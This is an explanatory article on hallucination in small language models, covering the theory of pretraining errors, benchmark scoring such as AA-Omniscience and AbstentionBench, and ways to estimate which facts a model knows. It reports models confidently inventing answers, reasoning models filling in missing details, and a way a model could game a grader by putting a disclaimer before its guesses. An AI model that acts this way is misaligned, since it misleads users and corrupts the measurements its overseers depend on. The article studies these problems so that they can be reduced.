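# Reducing hallucination in small language models: data filtering, training, and how the result is measured

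## Why small language models make things up

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run in data centers. Small language models run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card, which currently limits them to roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. In Liquid AI's LFM2 family, for example, the model with 2.6 billion parameters writes about 34 tokens a second on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

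Small language models answer quickly, work offline and keep the user's data on the device, but they hold fewer facts than large ones. When a small model lacks a fact, it often invents an answer and states it as confidently as a correct one. Researchers call this hallucination. The term covers any statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by a supplied document.

### Two kinds of hallucination

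In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt requested a day and month, and only if the model knew. The question was closed-book, meaning the model had to answer from memory, without documents or search. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three dates are false and therefore hallucinations.

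When a model is given a document to answer from, its answer is judged against that document. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) deals with questions about a Samsung smart TV, each accompanied by a section of the user manual. One sample answer says that the TV's universal guide lets the user search for shows, movies and music, and the sample evaluation finds no errors in it. Suppose the model had added that the guide also takes voice commands, and the manual section didn't mention voice. The addition would be a hallucination even if the TV did have the feature. An answer that keeps to the supplied document is faithful, but it isn't necessarily true, because it repeats any mistake in the passage it relies on.

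The literature has several names for this division. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts "factuality errors" and "faithfulness errors" from an earlier survey. Kalai and colleagues use an older pair, "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world. The two pairs do not match exactly. The voice-command claim, if true of the television, is unfaithful even though it contradicts neither the manual nor the world.

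### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. It adjusts the model's parameters to better predict each next token in a very large body of text (10 to 12 trillion tokens for LFM2). This produces a base model and supplies most of the facts the model will ever contain. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

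Few developers follow this list exactly. For LFM2, Liquid AI reports using supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, followed by model merging, which combines the parameters of several trained versions.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

Some hallucination comes from false statements in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models would hallucinate even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the full proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of the argument published in *Nature* in April 2026.

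The first step is to compare writing with judging. Imagine a quiz in which every item is a plausible statement and the task is to mark it valid or invalid. Half the items come from the true training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Nobody trained the base model for this quiz, but it can take it anyway, since it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as marked "valid" if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then ties the model's rate of false output to its quiz results:

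error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of erroneous ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration, which is explained below.

A model can fail the quiz in two ways, and both lead to false output. It can assign a high probability to a false statement, in which case it will generate that statement at a corresponding rate. It can also assign very low probabilities to true statements. A calibrated model assigns about as much total probability to its low-probability statements as the true distribution does. There are too few true statements among them to account for that total at such low probabilities, so the rest goes to false statements. In this sense, generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying text as valid.

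Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the probability threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to close this gap because it favors scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down when that would improve the model's predictions.

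No model can reliably tell true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern and are missing from its training text. A model can learn to judge the spelling of words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the task to labeling photographs of pets with their birthdays, which no algorithm could do accurately. If a person doesn't appear in the training text, a model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

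Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how many such people will come up. If a large sample contains many items that occur exactly once, it probably missed many more, and the share of one-off items in the sample estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate and prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least the singleton rate minus some correction terms.

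Suppose a training set contains a hundred million statements about birthdays, and twenty million of them each concern a person whom no other statement mentions. The singleton rate is then 20%. A new question drawn in the same way has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who never appeared in the training set, and a guess at that person's birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, so the expected error rate is just under 20%. The theorem guarantees a slightly lower minimum, because its bound subtracts 2/364, about half a percentage point, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements. For a hundred million statements, the second term is about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% under perfect calibration. For a million statements, it is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. The paper's "at least 20%" is therefore best read as a claim about very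 large collections.

The floor applies even to a model that has memorized every birthday it saw once, because those one-off birthdays are only used to estimate how many others are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes very close to the floor, so the bound could not be much higher. The capitals of countries, by contrast, recur throughout the training text. Their singleton rate is near zero, so the theorem sets no floor for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

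The bound depends on strong assumptions. The training text contains no errors, test questions come from the same distribution as the training prompts, each fact has a single correct answer chosen at random and independently of all other facts, and there is only one way to write that answer. Errors in the text, or several ways of stating a fact, would probably raise the error rate, while facts that can be partly inferred from others would presumably lower it. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had proved a similar bound without prompts or abstentions. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested that earlier bound empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They found that the exact coefficients varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they relied only on the qualitative relationship.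 That seems the right way to use the theory, which explains why obscure one-off facts are likely to cause errors but shouldn't be used to predict a particular model's error rate.

### Why the floor does not bind a model that can abstain

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because the bound depends on miscalibration, δ. If the training text answers most questions and the model answers none, δ is at least about as large as the singleton rate, and the bound falls to zero. Adding abstentions to the pretraining text does not eliminate errors in this way, because a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as its text does and still guesses on other questions.

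Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for anything else, would not hallucinate. Later training stages don't have to preserve calibration, and they could in principle teach a model to abstain wherever it would otherwise guess. In practice they have only partly done so, and Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on benchmarks that give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer.

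### What size changes

The singleton floor does not depend on model size, so two calibrated models trained on the same text have the same floor, even if one is a thousand times larger. If small models hallucinate more, the extra errors must come mainly from facts that appeared in the text, perhaps many times, but that the model failed to retain.

Kalai and colleagues classify such errors under "poor models". They give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of" and so makes the same prediction, whether the right ending is "her mind" or "his mind". On an even mix of the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. The *Nature* version applies the idea to scholarly references. Publications tend to be mentioned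 in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet Kalai and colleagues note that models have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A network with few parameters is less reliable still, since the estimates collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) range from about 2 to 3.6 bits of storage per parameter.

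Measurements suggest that smaller models store fewer facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the passage, or answer a question about the fact, eight times. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were correct. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts with no sign of storage fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. The largest commercial models had stored almost all of these facts, so they can be learned. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy on LAMA, a test of simple facts, of 12.5% for a model with 135 million parameters and 40.3% for one with 3 billion.

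Fluency declines much less than knowledge as models get smaller. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's model with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 of the 240 requested references, but only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B, from Alibaba, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Citation formats recur millions of times, so a small model learns the format long before it learns the contents.

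Across 16 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in reference quality, and the number of scholarly works on the topic accounted for a further 18%. Llama 3.1 8B gave fully verified references 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the 405B version. The prompt required ten references and forbade any commentary, which gave the models little opportunity to say "I don't know". The experiment therefore shows how well models can produce the form of a reference without knowing the facts, but it is weaker evidence of how often a small model would abstain if invited to.

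One remedy for a model's poor recall of facts is to supply them with the question. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models of three sizes with and without a passage containing the answer. On one set of questions, the passage multiplied accuracy by an average of 2.4 for the smallest size and 1.9 for the largest. Small models thus have the most to gain from a supplied document, but a model given a document can also add claims that the document does not contain.

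### Knowing more and recognizing what one does not know

A developer can reduce invented answers by getting more facts into the model, or by getting it to abstain when it lacks the facts to answer. Progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

To know more, a model must both store facts and be able to retrieve them. Calderon and colleagues found that in larger Gemma 3 models, a greater share of failures involved facts the model had stored but could not produce when asked an ordinary question. Retrieval matters less for the very smallest models, since they had not stored 85% of the facts.

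A model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know is much less closely tied to its size than its knowledge is. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of closed-book questions, found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly). NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better balance of right over wrong answers than peers of comparable or larger size. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that do not exist. Within the Qwen 3 family, models generally got better at declining to answer as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version hallucinated substantially more. So did the 70-billion version of Llama 3. In some cases, these two models hallucinated more than the smallest models in their families.

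OpenAI suggests that avoiding made-up answers may even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how reliable its answer is. This example is rather favorable to the small model, whose gaps seldom cover a whole language. More often it has learned part of a subject, as with the references that name a real book but give the wrong year.

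There is better evidence that small models have usable information about when to abstain but fail to use it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model began writing, they compared the scores of its most likely first token for an answer and its most likely first token for an abstention. In most cases, the difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance. The models still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Components in the earlier layers built up a push toward answering, and later components that favored abstention were often too weak to reverse it.

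Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That conclusion needs some care when applied to closed-book questions, because their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a document that lacked the necessary information. A question about a stranger's birthday does have a definite answer, so to abstain, a model needs some sign that the answer is missing from its memory.

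## Scoring answers given from memory

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that reports only the percentage of correct answers treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. A small model lacks most of the facts needed for a hard test, so this percentage doesn't show how often the model abstained and how often it made something up.

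### Three scores from one set of answers

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem using two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below give their figures, and the last two are calculated from those.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
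| Net score | −4 | −51 |

The scores have these definitions:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − correct)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini failed to give a correct answer to 78% of the questions. It answered 26% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 26/78, or 33%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 75/76, or 99%. The net score counts abstentions as zero and runs from −100 to 100.

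Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 99 and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48. With its 51 extra answers, o4-mini got two more questions right, so its accuracy was slightly higher, but it also got 49 more wrong. If the two models knew the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra answers were right.

Some benchmarks also report correct answers as a share of attempted questions, which is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. This score is easy to inflate, because a model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest gets 100%.

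### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect p − c(1 − p) points from giving it. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

Accuracy does not penalize wrong answers, so c is 0 and any chance of being right justifies a guess. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

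In the net score, c is 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. To see how much the choice of score matters, suppose a small model is asked 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them, a 40% chance on another 200 and a 5% chance on the other 700. Its expected results depend on which questions it answers.

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
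|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 205 | 795 | 20.5% | 100% | −59 |
| The best 300 | 170 | 130 | 17% | 16% | +4 |
| The best 100 | 90 | 10 | 9% | 1% | +8 |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, but ranking them by net score reverses their order by accuracy. A penalty of half a point would put the middle row first, because the threshold would then be one third and the 40% answers would be worth giving. No value of c is neutral, because c sets how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and that depends on what the model is used for.

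Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question itself. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. This is the formula above, solved for the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

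If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model that abstains often will score better under a harsh penalty and one that rarely abstains will score better under a mild penalty, so no model is best in general unless some model is always right. If the test states the penalty, a single model can be best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions under several stated penalties and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. Some school exams have long announced a similar penalty, as earlier versions of the American SAT did.

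Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of software repair. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little effect as long as most other tests reward guessing. The proposal assumes that a model can tell a 75% chance of being right from a 90% chance, and they leave open whether existing models can.

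### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The test's main result is the net score, which Artificial Analysis called the Omniscience Index until October 2026.

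*AA-Omniscience* reports that an automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. The system took facts from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and turned each into a question with one short answer. It then revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source text. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Artificial Analysis also ran the questions on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to keep the final set difficult. The paper acknowledges that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

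The models have no documents or search tools. The prompt names the topic and instructs the model to give only the answer. It also instructs the model to make clear when it doesn't know or needs more context, because this is better than a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For version 1, Artificial Analysis chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than three other models' grades did. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct, and "28.0" incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grade is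 "not attempted."

Partial answers count as zero in the net score, just as abstentions do. They also stay in the denominator of the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained)

One example in the grader's instructions is a question about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is a disclaimer that the model doesn't know the answer, followed by two guesses, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, even though one of the guesses is right. A model trained to abstain could therefore lower its hallucination rate by learning to put a disclaimer before its guesses, while still giving them to the user.

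Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed saturated questions (those that no longer separate the models) and the 600 questions it had published from version 1. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

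The benchmark also counts toward the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Sebastian Raschka lists these scores in a gallery of model designs and records the date and index version with each one, because scores from different index versions may differ due to the tests as well as the models.

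These weights create different incentives from the net score. A model that declines every question has a net score of 0, but in the Intelligence Index it gets 5 points out of 100, all for not hallucinating. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, with 12.8% accuracy and an 80% hallucination rate on version 1, would get about 2.3 points on the same part of the index. For a model that knows little and rarely guesses, a correct answer adds about twice as much to the index as a wrong one subtracts. This is equivalent to a penalty of one half, so the model raises its score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above about one third.

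### What the hallucination rate does not measure

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, but it answered 54% of the questions correctly, so at most 46% of its answers could have been wrong. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false, as a DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, did.

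The rate only covers questions that the model did not get right. To find the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, multiply by the share it did not get right:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave a false answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions. Qwen3.5 4B failed to answer 87.2% correctly and gave a false answer to 80% of those, or about 70% of all questions. The small model therefore has the lower hallucination rate (80% compared with 88%), even though it gave a false answer to far more of the questions. Ignoring partial answers, about 57% of the Gemini model's attempts were correct, compared with about 15% of the Qwen model's.

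A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only one answer in twenty is false. The rate is useful for describing what a model does when it lacks an answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will be misinformed.

Even the wrong share doesn't show how often users will get false answers, because it depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis selected its questions to be hard for the best models available, and someone asking a phone assistant for the capital of Peru is much less likely to get a false answer. To find out how often users will get false answers, a developer has to measure the wrong share on the kind of questions those users ask.

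### Scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (March 2026) gave scores on version 1 for two new Alibaba models and an older one. All three were reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B 2507 (older) | 12.7% | 84% | −61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | −56 |

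The newer 4B model scored 27 on the Intelligence Index (an earlier version than 5.0), up from 18 for the older one, but its accuracy on these questions was only a tenth of a percentage point higher, or about six more correct answers out of 6,000. Its slightly better net score came from guessing a little less. An even smaller model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking from Liquid AI, scored −83 on version 1, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*.

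Somewhat larger open models had the same weakness. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 in overall intelligence. On AA-Omniscience they scored −42 and −45, compared with −10 for GPT-5 at its low and medium reasoning settings.

The top score on version 1 rose quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 33 in early 2026. It answered 55% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly, while Qwen3.5 9B answered about 70% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 shortly before the version changed, according to Artificial Analysis.

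Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows that Gemini 4 Carbon led on version 1.1 in early November 2026 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but it also answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (its accuracy minus its net score). Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not in the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

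### Questions that nobody can answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer that some model could have learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, tests whether a model withholds a definitive answer when it should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with others that it should. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

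Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions into six groups: those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, lack a necessary detail in the background information, or leave it unclear what the user wants. To make more questions with missing details, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They kept the originals as answerable counterparts.

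The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Abstention includes caveats, partial answers, and statements that part of the question is unanswerable, as well as a plain "I don't know". Llama 3.1 8B, itself a small model, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, so a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much.

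Recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of questions without known answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made very little difference. Averaged over the datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 did about equally well with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, whereas closed-book accuracy rises clearly with size. This makes sense because knowing more facts doesn't help with the dog's weight. No model has the missing information, and the clue that it is missing is in the question.

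Reasoning training teaches a model to work through intermediate steps and usually rewards it for reaching the correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found, surprisingly, that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the information missing from a question and then solved the completed problem.

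Increasing s1.1's reasoning from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. In many cases, then, the reasoning included a problem with the question, but the final answer was still definite.

Both of those models are too large for a phone, but the researchers found a related effect in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its developers have published a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing background information. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers biases a model toward giving definite answers. That fits the threshold formula,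 since a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for everything else sets c to 0.

The SimpleQA results suggest that the reward matters more than reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, which do not reason before answering. Among later reasoning models, o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Unlike the comparisons in AbstentionBench, these don't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in other ways, but they do show that a reasoning model can abstain often.

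Kirichenko and colleagues also tried an easier remedy, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that described situations where the model should not answer. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

### What the benchmarks can show about a small model

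On AA-Omniscience, a small model's score depends mostly on how often it abstains. Qwen3.5 4B answered 12.8% of the version 1 questions correctly and had a net score of −57. If it had declined every question it got wrong, its score would have been about +13. Doubling its accuracy to 25.6% while keeping its hallucination rate at 80% would have raised the score only to about −34.

This makes the benchmark sensitive to training that reduces guessing, but worse at showing whether the model has learned when to abstain. Qwen3.5 4B could gain 70 points by abstaining perfectly, and it would gain 57 of those just by refusing every question. *AA-Omniscience* acknowledges that a model that always refused would have placed fourth of the 36 models tested at launch. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis has since reported that MiniCPM5-1B, one of the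 smallest models on the list, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1, at 1%.

A lower penalty would not solve the problem. The paper suggests deducting half a point for a wrong answer, which would reward a model for attempting questions it has a 40% chance of getting right. But a small model that guesses at everything would still score well below zero, while one that refuses every question would still score zero.

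AbstentionBench depends less on what the model has memorized, and it includes answerable questions, so abstaining too often lowers precision. This makes it a fairer test of whether a small model can detect a defective question. But a good result is only weak evidence that the model won't invent birthdays or case names, because the questions that prompt those inventions are not defective.

Neither benchmark shows whether a model could have answered a factual question it declined. On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5 4B would score zero for declining a question whether or not it knew the answer. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of which facts the model knows.

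## Estimating which facts a model knows

A developer needs to label each question by whether the model knows the answer before filtering unfamiliar facts out of its training data or teaching it to abstain when it lacks an answer. One small model may know a fact that another doesn't, so the developer has to test the model itself.

A single answer is weak evidence of what a language model knows, because the model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows ten replies from a further-trained Llama 3.1 8B to a question about the city where Batman was born. Eight of the answers were Gotham City, one was New York City and one was Wayne Manor.

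### Labeling by repeated sampling

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question k times, with random sampling turned on.
2. Compare each answer with a reference answer.
3. Divide the number of correct answers by k. The result is avg@k.
4. Label the fact known if avg@k reaches an upper threshold and unknown if it falls to a lower one. Discard anything in between.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and labeled a fact known if at least seven were correct and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and creative works, and labeled 3,565 facts known and 9,931 unknown. About 5% of the questions fell into neither group. The share labeled known was 79% for capitals of countries and regions but only 6% for people's birthplaces.

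The prompt in step 1 should require an answer. Otherwise "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, and a model that often abstains appears to know less than it does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* therefore tells the model to "give your best short answer, even if uncertain".

Step 2 can introduce more error than the sampling does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) checked two automatic graders against carefully reviewed grades for 240 replies from small models. Matching replies to a list of accepted answers gave the right grade 83.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a language model used as a grader. More samples don't fix this kind of error, because if the list lacks a valid spelling of a name, the grader may mark that spelling wrong all ten times.

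### avg@k and pass@k

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on any one attempt. avg@k estimates p. A related measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of the k answers is correct, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gets a fact right 20% of the time, its avg@8 is 20% on average, but it has an 83% chance of passing pass@8, which requires only one correct answer in eight attempts. With 100 attempts, a pass is almost certain.

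pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where an automatic test can pick out the one attempt that works. Someone asking a phone for a birthplace sees one answer and has no such test, so avg@k is the better basis for a label. It also fits the scoring rules described earlier. Under the net score, for example, answering pays when p is above 50%. Some reinforcement learning methods use avg@k in the reward as well.

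A high pass@k with a low avg@k may mean that the model has stored a fact but seldom retrieves it. It may also mean that the question has few plausible answers. For example, a model that guesses a film's genre eight times will often be right at least once.

### Sampling error

avg@k is only an estimate, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

With eight samples and a true probability of a correct answer of p = 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. If the model gets a fact right 20% of the time, all eight samples will be wrong about 17% of the time (0.8^8). Eight wrong answers out of eight are therefore still compatible with a p as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

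These errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose a developer labels a fact known if more than half of eight answers are correct, and unknown otherwise. A fact with p = 60% will be labeled unknown 41% of the time, and one with p = 40% will be labeled known 17% of the time. Two facts with the same p can therefore get different labels, and abstention training would then teach the model to answer one question and decline the other.

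Using two thresholds and discarding the middle makes the worst mistakes rarer. The binomial distribution gives these results for the rule of seven out of ten:

| True chance of a correct answer | Labeled known | Discarded | Labeled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |
| 50% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 60% | 38% | 56% | 5% |
| 70% | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

However, this method removes most borderline questions, where deciding whether to answer is hardest. A test set built the same way will make any abstention method look better than it is.

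Estimating p to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 96 samples, and halving that margin takes four times as many. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 samples per question, which keeps the standard error at or below 5 points. Doing the same for all of PopQA would take 1.4 million answers. Taking about ten samples per question, and then more only where the estimate is close to a threshold, would require fewer.

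Training may still work when some facts are mislabeled as known or unknown. Yang, Qiu and colleagues tried thresholds from three to eight out of ten, and their method reduced hallucination by similar amounts at each one, although looser thresholds separated known from unknown facts less cleanly.

### Estimates that need no answer key

Much training data has no reference answers, but a developer can still ask the model the same question several times and measure how far its answers agree. If seven of ten answers mean the same thing, the agreement score is 0.7. The reasoning is that a model's answers will agree when it knows a fact and vary when it is guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, as a prominent example of this approach. NOVA, a method for filtering training data, bases its familiarity measures on a similar idea.

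Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, takes account of the whole spread of answers. A second language model first groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This is the version in *HalluScan* (2026). *OpenHalDet* (2026) instead weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

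Suppose a model answers a question about a composer's birthplace ten times. Four answers are "She was born in Lyon", two are "Her birthplace is Lyon", three name Marseille and one names Paris. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

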